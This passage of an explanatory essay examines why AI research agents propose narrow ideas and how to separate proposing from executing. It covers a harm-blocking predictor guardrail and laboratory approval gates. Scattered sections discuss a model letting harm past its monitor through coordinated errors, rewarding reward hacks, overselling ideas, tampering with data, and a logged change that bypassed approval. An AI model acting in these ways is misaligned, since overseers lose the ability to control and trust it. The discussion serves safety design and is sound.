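GX-Chen and colleagues produced a similar collapse in a controlled experiment. They asked a language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. At several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. Every run included a penalty, so including one does not ensure variety.

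Their remedy is to replace every reward that reaches a threshold with a new one, which is higher the rarer the output is under the base model. The best policy then produces all the outputs that reached the threshold equally often. In the version of the tumour example where E is best, A, B, C and E would each make up 24% of the proposals with a threshold of 0.70 and β at 0.1.

The method also worked outside language. On two drug-design tasks, it found an average of 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, though the two were about equal on broader measures of chemical variety. But the adjustment depends only on an output's reward and rarity, so it boosts a rare hack that reaches the threshold as much as a rare discovery.

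### One attempt or hundreds

Reward maximisation can also narrow the range of problems that a model can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers it on the harder one to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the easier one and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, which the trained model never solves.

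Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The researchers had removed the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its base, so that penalty cannot explain the fall.

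They also tried a penalty of 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This is the opposite of what Owkin reports. It is also surprising, because the base model does well with many attempts, so staying closer to it should help. The test covered only one penalty strength, and it counted solved problems rather than different ideas.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve, so training can add new ideas if the examples contain them. The reinforcement-learning results come from fairly small models and do not establish a limit on the much larger systems that have since solved major mathematical problems.

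### A taste for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the people who rate answers cause some of the narrowing. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward, leaving out noise, as

R(x) = u(x) + α · ln π(x),

where u(x) is the true usefulness of answer x and π(x) is its probability under the base model. If α is positive, people give typical answers a higher rating than their usefulness justifies.

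To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and compared their helpfulness ratings. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for typical answers may be a preference for clear writing.

Under a KL penalty, such a reward changes the best policy to one that produces x with probability proportional to

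π(x)^γ · exp(u(x)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally useful, those that were already common become more common. Suppose the five hypotheses about the tumour are equally useful and α is twice β, so γ is 3. A's share of proposals then rises from 40% to 64%, while E's falls from one in 100 to about one in 100,000. A stronger penalty would bring γ closer to 1, so the raters' taste would reduce E's share less.

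Reward models may add distortions of their own. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. Reward model scores matched the average human rating less closely for answers of similar quality. Reward models may therefore score one answer above another that people consider equally good, and training to maximise reward would then amplify the difference.

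### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues also found that language models repeat themselves and one another. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. If closeness to the base model were the only cause, different developers' base models would already have to favour the same answers. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they mention pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities.

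The figures exaggerate how similar the ideas are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, partly because answers to one question share its topic and format. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows how varied people's answers would have been.

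### Where the variety disappears

Some developers release copies of a model from each stage of its training, so researchers can see when variety falls. The first stage after the base model is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often comes next, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning follows.

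Zhang and colleagues had each version of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. On their scale, diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. The drop under DPO fits the idea that raters prefer typical answers, but about 70% of the total loss happened during fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarising, programming and creative writing. They gave each version the same prompt 16 times and measured the average embedding distance between its answers. Two training sequences used the same three methods but different data. In a third, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no KL penalty.

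| Change, in percentage points of the base model's diversity | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | not used |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The reasoning models probably lost so much variety during fine-tuning because just two other models had written their example answers. The instruction-following models learned from more sources and kept more variety at that stage, then lost it under DPO. Imitation of narrow examples is therefore a strong alternative to all four proposed causes. It can also make a KL penalty a source of narrowness if designers use the narrow fine-tuned model as the base policy, because the penalty keeps later training close to that model.

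The 93% result suggests that reinforcement learning without a penalty doesn't always destroy variety, contrary to Owkin's experience. But these models may have kept their variety because training barely changed them. They answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly on a school mathematics test, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished reasoning model.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from narrowing among correct answers, which accounted for less than 10% of the fall in variety on one programming test but 83% on a test of following instructions. Making the same distinction for research proposals would require testing the discarded ideas.

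Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can be too varied as well as too alike, and that fine-tuning can correct either problem. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers that divide a chat into turns also make a model's answers more alike.

The papers an AI scientist reads may also narrow its proposals. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models rely too heavily on retrieved papers, which can make their ideas more conservative. This may have affected Tang and Yang's agents, which all began with five related papers.

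### Asking for more variety

After DPO, the Tulu model could still produce many unusual ideas that it rarely offered by default. When Zhang and colleagues prompted it for several answers together with their probabilities, its diversity was about 30%, almost three times the figure for an ordinary prompt and two-thirds of the base model's. A different prompt could not have brought these ideas back if training had erased them.

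The stated probabilities may not be what helps, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did about as well as, or worse than, asking the model for all the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased variety.

These experiments did not test whether the recovered ideas were good science. Shahhosseini and colleagues note that training for novelty often works in storytelling but carries over poorly to science, where an idea must also fit the evidence. Designers of an AI scientist could easily try such a prompt before concluding that caution has narrowed its proposals, but they would still have to test the extra proposals.

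### Refusals and training against hacks

There is little evidence on whether training models to refuse requests narrows their proposals. A model that has learned to decline questions about dangerous pathogens might also avoid unusual hypotheses about harmless ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model that differ only in their safety training. The comparisons of Tulu and Olmo don't isolate safety training, because they follow whole stages of training that serve several purposes.

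Zhang and colleagues report that their prompt increased variety without making models less safe. This is indirect evidence that refusals are not the main cause of narrow proposals, because if refusals were suppressing the missing answers, more variety should have come with fewer refusals. But the gains came largely from tasks such as poems, stories and jokes, which seldom call for a refusal. The effect of hedging is even harder to assess, since a model can add "this may not work" to a bold hypothesis without changing the idea.

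None of these studies isolates the effect of training against reward hacking on the variety of a model's proposals. To test this directly, researchers would train copies of one model on the same research tasks, with and without a particular protection against reward hacking, and then ask each copy for hundreds of proposals. They would have to carry out a sample of the proposals, because a count of different ideas would include worthless ones.

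Theory suggests that a strong KL penalty would keep the trained model close to its base model, so its proposals would be about as varied and about as good as the base model's. The penalty would also prevent training from making a rare but excellent idea common.

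## Separating the proposer from the executor

A KL penalty in training discourages rare ideas, even those nobody would act on. Splitting an AI scientist into a proposer and an executor lets designers leave ideas unrestricted and apply caution to the steps that change something.

Designers can separate permissions by giving the proposer no tools for acting, as The Agentic Scientist does with its ideation agent. They can also separate training, so that the proposer is never rewarded for what its proposals bring about. Separate training is still needed when the proposer has no tools, because it may still have learned to write whatever gets people to do certain things.

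### Two standards for one idea

Proposals and actions need different standards because a mistaken action can do more harm than a mistaken proposal. Suppose a hypothesis about a tumour has a 2% chance of being right, and being right would save 1,000 hours of research. The expected saving is 20 hours, so the hypothesis is worth proposing if it takes one hour to read, and worth testing on cells if that takes ten. The same evidence would not justify testing it on patients, who could be harmed for a 2% chance of saving research time.

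In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a related distinction between the context of discovery, which is how a thinker arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is how the thinker defends it to others. He held that the theory of knowledge deals only with justification, so an idea's strange origin does not count against it. But he was writing about what people should believe, whereas a gate controls what they may do. A hypothesis needs no justification before a test, since the test is supposed to provide it, and a well-justified hypothesis may still be too dangerous to test.

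In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention, by analogy with evolution. People produce ideas without knowing in advance which will work, then keep those that meet some criterion. The variation is blind in this sense, but it need not be random. If Campbell was right, caution does less damage when it affects which ideas people keep than when it affects which ideas occur to them.

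### Proposing with less information

Xu and colleagues based an AI scientist on Campbell's idea. They suspected that a model given a detailed description of a task would default to the methods people usually apply to it, so they withheld details from the proposer.

Claude Opus 5 wrote several summaries of each task, and the researchers measured in bits how much each one revealed. After reading a 10-bit summary, a language model assigns the full description about 1,000 times higher probability. One task was to find genes whose activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. An 11-bit summary described only samples on a grid and features to rank, while a 22-bit summary identified the features as genes.

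The proposer read only a summary of the task, then searched the literature and chose one paper with one mechanism worth borrowing. A separate implementation stage then read the full task description and turned the mechanism into a program.

Five models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked on 12 tasks in biology, spacecraft navigation, machine learning and neuroscience. Each model made 112 proposals per task in each condition. The researchers scored creativity as the product of originality, utility and non-obviousness.

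| Average score | Limited information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of the top 1% of proposals | 0.530 | 0.462 |
| Utility of the top 1% of proposals | 0.571 | 0.524 |
| Originality of all proposals | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| Non-obviousness of all proposals | 0.713 | 0.609 |

The standard errors for creativity and utility are about 0.04, so chance could explain much of the difference in those two rows. The difference in non-obviousness is far larger than its standard errors, which are below 0.02.

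Other prompts did worse on creativity. When the proposer looked for the papers it considered most helpful, its best proposals scored 0.530 for utility but only 0.117 for creativity. They worked about as well as the others, but their success was easy to predict. A prompt that asked for analogies with other fields reached 0.429 for creativity. Five researchers with PhD-level training rated the non-obviousness of 150 successful proposals on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced them. The limited-information proposals averaged 3.64 and the analogies 2.97.

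Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model in which the probability of proposing idea i is proportional to

exp(λ · aᵢ),

where aᵢ is how strongly the task suggests the idea, and λ grows with the amount of information. Suppose the task suggests one idea with strength 1 and another with strength 0. When λ is 1, the proposer picks the suggested idea 73% of the time, and when λ is 4, it does so 98% of the time. If the best ideas are ones that the task does not suggest, more information also makes the best proposal in a batch worse. These results follow directly from the assumption about λ, so the evidence for the effect has to come from the experiments.

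### Learning which proposals to keep

For retention, Xu and colleagues trained a selector to predict which proposals are worth a resource-intensive test. The selector is a 9-billion-parameter language model that reads the task and the proposal's finished code and returns a score. They trained it on 40,733 earlier proposals for the same 12 tasks, together with their results.

Training compared proposals in the top 5% with others from the same run. If a top proposal gets score sᵢ and an ordinary one gets sⱼ, the loss is

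ln(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The loss is 0.05 when the top proposal scores three points higher and 3.05 when it scores three points lower. The selector only has to keep the best proposals out of the half it discards, so it does not need to predict exact results.

On 5,783 new proposals, the selector discarded half and kept 82% of the top 5% by utility and 79% of the top 5% by creativity. Discarding at random would have kept 50% of each. In a batch of 1,000 proposals, the selector would save 500 tests and lose about 9 of the 50 most useful proposals.

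Language models that judged the proposals without this training kept fewer of the best ones, and showing them the results of four similar proposals did not significantly help. This agrees with the evidence that AI agents are poor judges of their own ideas. It also suggests that a large record of results can improve selection, though such a record is hard to get in fields where each test is slow.

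Xu and colleagues also added both parts to an existing AI scientist, SimpleTES, and it reached higher final scores on all five tasks they tried. For spotting anomalies in data, the best program applied an idea from the physics of superconductors, where mismatched particles can still form pairs, to combine two measures of abnormality that often disagree. It scored 0.679, compared with 0.629 for the original SimpleTES and 0.491 for the best standard method. Testing this exotic idea only required running an ordinary program for at most five minutes.

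The study tested creativity but not safety. The selector learned to keep proposals that score well, so a program that exploited a flaw in the scoring would have counted as a good example. This kind of selective retention cannot replace a gate that checks what a proposal might damage.

### A scientist that only predicts

Xu and colleagues used ordinary language models as proposers, with whatever tendencies their training had given them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want a proposer with no goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. Training fits the system's parameters to a fixed set of data and never involves acting in the world and receiving a reward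 for the outcome.

Such a system could still take part in research. It would propose theories and then suggest the experiments that best distinguish between them. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would begin again. An experiment's value is its expected information gain,

H(theories) − E[H(theories | result)],

where H is the entropy of the system's beliefs. The gain is the amount of uncertainty about the theories that the result should remove.

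The three world-models in the earlier example of pessimism agree about the familiar assay, so running it has an expected information gain of zero. They disagree about the new assay, which has an expected gain of 0.23 bits. The disagreement that makes a pessimistic agent avoid the new assay would make Scientist AI suggest it. The proposer and executor are separate because the same uncertainty can be a reason both to propose an experiment and to be careful about running it.

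*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument and specifies how to prepare the data. Most text enters as a record that someone made a claim, and the system must estimate separately whether the claim is true. The system can therefore give weight to a theory most scientists reject if the measurements support it. It starts with a preference for short theories, which need not be familiar. But a system that proposes theories in proportion to their probability will still seldom propose one it considers unlikely.

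The 2026 paper also states that separate training requires designers never to reward, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what happened after people used its answers. They must not even choose between two saved versions by comparing how accurate each version's forecasts were in use, since a predictor can improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers, as long as those consequences do not affect which version the designers keep.

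### The predictor as a guardrail

Scientist AI could also serve as the gate for other agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, both with the action and without it. In the 2026 version, the system blocks the action if

logit P(harm | act) − logit P(harm | abstain) ≥ α,

where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and the designers choose α.

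Suppose α is 0.5. An experiment that raises the chance of a fire from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so the guardrail blocks it. One that raises the chance from 10% to 11% adds only 0.11 and is allowed, even though the increase in probability is ten times as large. The rule limits the increase relative to the existing risk, so designers would need a lower α, or a separate limit, for work that is already dangerous.

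The guardrail helps only if the predictor is honest about harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a predictor whose answers would let a serious harm through. They consider harms that need many coordinated errors, such as a system escaping human control by making a long series of risky steps look safe. Their theorem is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Suppose untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of them. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

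The proof is a short averaging argument, so the result depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because coordinated errors are rare among all the ways of being wrong, and that C should be modest because training contains no signal that points towards harmful outcomes. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

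For a laboratory, the theorem's main limitation is that it does not cover accidental errors. A single experiment that the guardrail wrongly approves could cause an explosion, without a coordinated series of errors. The predictor is also limited by its data, which are scarcest for unfamiliar experiments. Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. That would bring back the aversion to the unfamiliar, but only in deciding which experiments to run, and people could still read the proposal.

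### Approval in working laboratories

Two laboratory systems from November 2026 use simpler gates. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in Toronto that runs a chemical analyser. The team wanted to find the best way to make an orange-dye compound from a simpler molecule.

 The agent proposed 28 reactions, combining six oxidants at four strengths with four controls, and chemists reviewed the design before anyone prepared the samples.

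The researcher then approved a set of limits once for the whole campaign. These limits fixed the objective, the measurement method, the samples the agent could use, and the volume and number of injections into the analyser. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. From then on, the agent chose what to measure next, but it could reach the hardware only through software that checked every request against the limits and the state of the instrument.

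The log records 12 requests that the software refused in the first 52 minutes, including one for an injection before the researcher had given permission. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. However, one change bypassed the approval procedure. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record.

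In replays of the recorded data, the agent reached the best reaction at about its seventh injection, while a random order took 14.5 injections on average. But the agent had little freedom during the campaign. The design of the screen left more room for new ideas, and people reviewed the design before execution.

In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead require approval at each step. Their system, InstrMCP, connects agents to physics instruments. Before an agent can change an instrument's settings, the experimentalist must approve the change in a dialog box. A separate program scans the agent's code for dangerous commands.

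Their experiments did not test this gate, because they used simulated instruments and granted approval automatically. But across 1,850 runs on 37 tasks, agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements and only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them. A person who approves every instrument setting may therefore oversee a well-run experiment and still receive a wrong conclusion. When the agents got clean data and only had to analyse it, their analysis scores rose by an average of 26 percentage points. This gain may have come from dividing the work, from the better data, or from both. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are also well behind current ones.

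*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo where AI handles approval. People set operating limits in advance, and a safety agent must approve each experimental design before measurement. Another agent, acting as principal investigator, judges whether research questions are worth pursuing, and it rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours.

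Although the proposers worked independently, 52 of their first 56 fresh proposals repeated a few ideas. A manager agent then listed these ideas and told the proposers to avoid them, and the next nine proposals explored seven new directions. The question the principal investigator finally accepted was a revision of one it had rejected. In this case, strict selection widened the range of ideas because the proposers received the reasons for rejection.

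### When a proposal is already an action

An AI scientist that can only write still changes the world if people act on what it writes, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. Even a system that aims only at accuracy may have a choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose funders follow its forecasts, so that a line of research gets money and succeeds if the system predicts success, but loses its money and fails if the system predicts failure. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one the system gives.

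One reply is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which removes its influence from the calculation. This works well for much of science, because cells respond to a compound the same way regardless of what anyone predicted. It works less well for funding, because funders want to know what will happen after they read the forecast.

In the 2026 argument, releasing an answer instead counts as an action. The predictor estimates what the release would cause, and the guardrail withholds the answer if the added risk of harm is too high. If several self-fulfilling answers remain, ordinary code chooses among them using criteria that people can inspect.

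These replies deal with manipulation better than with influence. A system that has never gained anything from its readers' behaviour has no learned reason to steer them, but an accurate recipe for a dangerous pathogen is harmful whatever the motives behind it. "Propose anything" therefore has to mean anything that is safe for readers to have. This standard is much looser than the one for execution and does not rule out ideas that are merely strange, but in a few fields proposals will need their own safety check before release.

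The reply about motives also does not cover the AI scientists now in use. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which reward a model for how its answers affect readers. A proposer built on such a model may have learned to make its ideas sound better than they are, and taking away its tools would not change that.

### Learning from surprises

People who run their own experiments notice things they were not looking for, and many discoveries began with an odd result. A proposer that never touches the equipment might miss these results.

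The experiment by Mansouri and colleagues shows how an unexpected result can pass from the executor to the proposer. The agents had derived a rule for the minimum number of calibration measurements needed to predict the behaviour of quantum spins in diamond. The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria the principal investigator had set in advance, but two control checks failed. The agent running the experiment traced the failure to a drifting signal, which included a 2.9% jump when someone switched on the room lights. The principal investigator, which had no direct contact with the instrument, declared the run inconclusive and specified a new one, which passed every check.

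This worked because the agent at the instrument recorded and reported the anomaly. The principal investigator had also asked for controls that could reveal a problem. A surprise would have been lost if no control was designed to catch it and the executor did not think it worth mentioning.

Scientist AI takes a similar approach. It learns from every experiment that people run, because the results join its data. In the 2026 version, the results can also serve as background for the current question, but they may change the predictor's parameters only in a later training run. The predictor therefore updates more slowly than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which can adjust its parameters after each result.

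Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a proposer may not need all the information the rest of the system has. Their proposer did better with less information about the task, while their selector depended on thousands of past results. But they withheld a description of the task, not experience of working on it, so they did not show that such experience makes a proposer less creative.

A strict gate makes the problem worse. If it blocks every unfamiliar experiment, data stay scarce where the theories' predictions differ, so the guardrail remains uncertain about those experiments and keeps blocking them. A pessimistic agent without a mentor gets stuck with its familiar assay in the same way. Unlike that agent, Scientist AI can identify the experiment that would resolve the uncertainty, so a person can decide whether the answer is worth the risk.

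### Turning a predictor into an agent

The last objection is that a system which only answers questions is easy to turn into one that acts. Someone can ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the answer, include the result in the next question, and repeat. After enough rounds, the predictor and the loop together pursue the goal, although neither would alone.

Bengio and colleagues described this conversion themselves in 2025. As a technical safeguard, their predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan forward by itself. A person could still supply that memory, and the team relies on guardrails, security and law to address deliberate misuse. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues placed any agency in ordinary code around the predictor, where people can read the goals and check each action. They left the safety of complete agents built this way to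 future work.

The objection is largely correct, and it applies to more than misuse. A research cycle is a loop of this kind: the system proposes an experiment, someone runs it, and the result shapes the next proposal. Asking for the most informative experiment also gives the loop a goal, which can be met in bad ways. For example, an experiment that tampers with the source of the data might appear to settle a question. The 2025 paper suggests excluding such experiments from those the system may consider, which requires designers to recognise the tampering.

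The split still allows someone to stop the loop in every round. How much protection that gives depends on how often anyone uses it. With InstrMCP, a person sees each change to an instrument before it happens. In Toronto, the researcher approved the limits once, and a background program started a new turn for the agent whenever results arrived. During the eight and a half hours without a message, the system was in practice an agent, and its safety depended on the list of things it could not do.

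## Who approves an unfamiliar proposal

A person or model that can stop an AI scientist also decides which of its ideas get tested. If that approver rejects whatever looks strange, the approval step brings back the caution that designers kept out of the proposer, and letting the AI propose freely achieves little.

An approver may consider whether a proposal is safe to try or whether it is likely to succeed. A proposal needs approval only for safety. A harmless experiment that fails uses up time and money, and a laboratory can limit both with a budget.

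### Safe to try or likely to work

The chance of failure and the chance of harm are easy to confuse because both are called "risk". Funders call a project risky when it will probably fail, and safety engineers call it risky when it may hurt someone. Suppose an AI scientist submits the two proposals below, and the approver rates each by the chance that something goes wrong, counting both a failed experiment and a fire. The numbers are invented.

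| Proposal | Chance of working | Chance of a fire | Combined "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a larger batch with a familiar reaction | 80% | 1% | 21% |
| Simulate an odd mechanism on a computer | 3% | 0% | 97% |

An approver who rejects any proposal with less than a 50% chance of success would allow the one that might start a fire and block the harmless simulation. Rejecting proposals with more than a 0.5% chance of starting a fire, regardless of their chance of success, would reverse both decisions. Whether the simulation's 3% chance of success justifies the computing time would then be a budget decision.

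Real proposals show the same pattern. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers about language models. For each experiment, the proposing model named in advance a result that would count as success. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including those the proposer had ranked low, and AI auditors judged the outcomes. Experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest, but they produced the named result less often. Approving only experiments that were likely to succeed would therefore have excluded many of the non-obvious ones without improving quality.

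Part of the difference comes from how the agents defined success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the non-obvious experiments, and they also set stricter tests than the other models. The reviewers, which were also AI models, still found useful evidence about the hypothesis in half of the sound experiments that missed their targets.

### What 6,749 scientists preferred

To find out how scientists judge AI ideas, Evans and colleagues contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The team extracted the puzzle and background from each paper, removed anything that revealed the scientists' own hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose alternatives. The team asked each scientist to rate five clearly different AI hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt them.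 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Evans and colleagues then estimated what made scientists favour one idea over another. On a nine-point scale, an extra point for probability raised willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. An idea therefore needed about two and a half extra points of novelty to offset the loss of one point of probability. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, perhaps because failed experiments cost more there.

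Scientists also preferred ideas like their own. When two ideas had the same ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, scientists were about 0.13 points more willing to adopt the one whose embedding was 0.1 closer to their own hypothesis. They also rated closer ideas as more probable and less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they didn't rate their quality any lower. This matters for an approval process because institutions tend to give such decisions to senior people.

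None of the ratings concerned safety. The scientists were also deciding what they would pursue themselves, and someone who wouldn't spend a year on an unlikely idea might still let a machine test it overnight. Approvers probably share the preference that the survey measured, but it didn't measure how often they would act on it.

Letting a model decide creates other problems. Evans and colleagues gave three models the same rating form, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question. The models rated most ideas in the upper middle of the scale, so their ratings are little help in choosing among them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than experts do.

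Asking a model how novel a proposal is may not help decide whether to approve it. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that a model rated as more novel were less likely to match later published papers, with a correlation of −0.29. The paper attributes this to models overvaluing ideas that merely sound novel. However, an idea far ahead of its field would match no later paper either.

Training a model on human ratings brings its judgments closer to those of scientists. Evans and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, and in 69% of pairs of biology ideas it picked the one that a scientist had rated more novel. For comparison, human conference reviewers agree about which of two submissions is better 61% of the time. Such a model could automate the scientists' caution, but because it scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately, a laboratory could give novelty more weight than the scientists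 did.

### How experts score strange grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied approvers who had real money to award. They ran a grant competition for research on endocrine disease at a US medical school and recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, for likely impact on a ten-point scale, without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores.

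Boudreau and colleagues described each proposal with standard medical keywords and measured its novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the literature. A little novelty raised scores, but high novelty lowered them, mainly for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which misses the initial rise, put the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

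Their other main result is more reliable because it comes from the random assignment. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and the closest evaluator scored about one point lower than the most distant. This is compatible with the survey result, because the survey measured resemblance to a scientist's own hypothesis, whereas the grant experiment measured closeness to an evaluator's field. A specialist can favour hypotheses like their own and still see more flaws in other people's work.

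A laboratory that sends every strange proposal to the specialist in the closest field should therefore expect low scores. A specialist's skill at finding flaws is valuable in judging safety, where a missed flaw can injure someone, but it may lead the specialist to reject a harmless idea that deserves a cheap test.

Other research on grants supports the same conclusion. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, gave reviewers invented comments on proposals and found that a proposal's risks predicted its score more strongly than its strengths did. The evidence review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* concludes that peer review is "probably anti-innovation".

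### Why review before the work is cautious

Reviewers can favour cautious proposals even if they reason perfectly. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, explain this with a model that compares review before an experiment (ex ante) with review afterwards (ex post). It has four steps:

1. Each scientist assigns probabilities to competing claims and updates them by Bayes' rule when a result arrives.
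2. A result is worth as much as it improves someone's beliefs. If it changes nobody's beliefs, it is worth nothing.
3. Before the experiment, its expected value is Σ P(y) · v(y), where P(y) is the probability of result y and v(y) is the value of the change in belief that y would cause.
4. This value depends on whose beliefs supply P(y) and whose beliefs change.

Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the last step with a test that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In their example, 70% of researchers are almost certain there is none, and 30% are equally certain there is. Researchers who have to change their minds value the result at 1, and the others value it at 0.

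| Who values the test | Whose beliefs supply the odds | Whose beliefs count as changing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who is only curious | The researcher's | The researcher's | 0 |
| A researcher who wants to publish | The researcher's | Colleagues' | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| A reviewer who considers their own learning | The reviewer's | The reviewer's | 0 |
| A reviewer who considers the whole field | The reviewer's | The field's | 0.42 on average |

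If 70% of researchers in a field doubt that there is life on Mars and 30% believe there is, a doubter expects a test to change the minds of the 30%, while a believer expects it to change the minds of the 70%. Reviewers who consider only their own learning see no point in the test, because each expects to be right. The field then stays divided over a question that one experiment could settle. If reviewers instead value the test by the share of the field whose minds they expect it to change, its average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

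For less extreme beliefs, Gross and Bergstrom use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Under this score, moving from probability r to probability q is worth (q − r)². Suppose that an AI scientist is 90% sure a compound blocks a certain enzyme, that all the reviewers give this a 10% chance, and that a test would settle the matter. A positive result would be worth 0.81 to the reviewers, and a negative one 0.01. The expected value of the test is then

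- 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73 by the AI scientist's odds
- 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 by the reviewers' odds.

The reviewers would value a question on which they were evenly undecided at 0.25, so they would choose it over the compound. But if someone tested the compound anyway and it worked, they would value the result at 0.81, nine times what they had expected. Review before the test replaces the researcher's odds with the reviewers', but review afterwards lets the researcher benefit from an unusual belief that turns out to be right.

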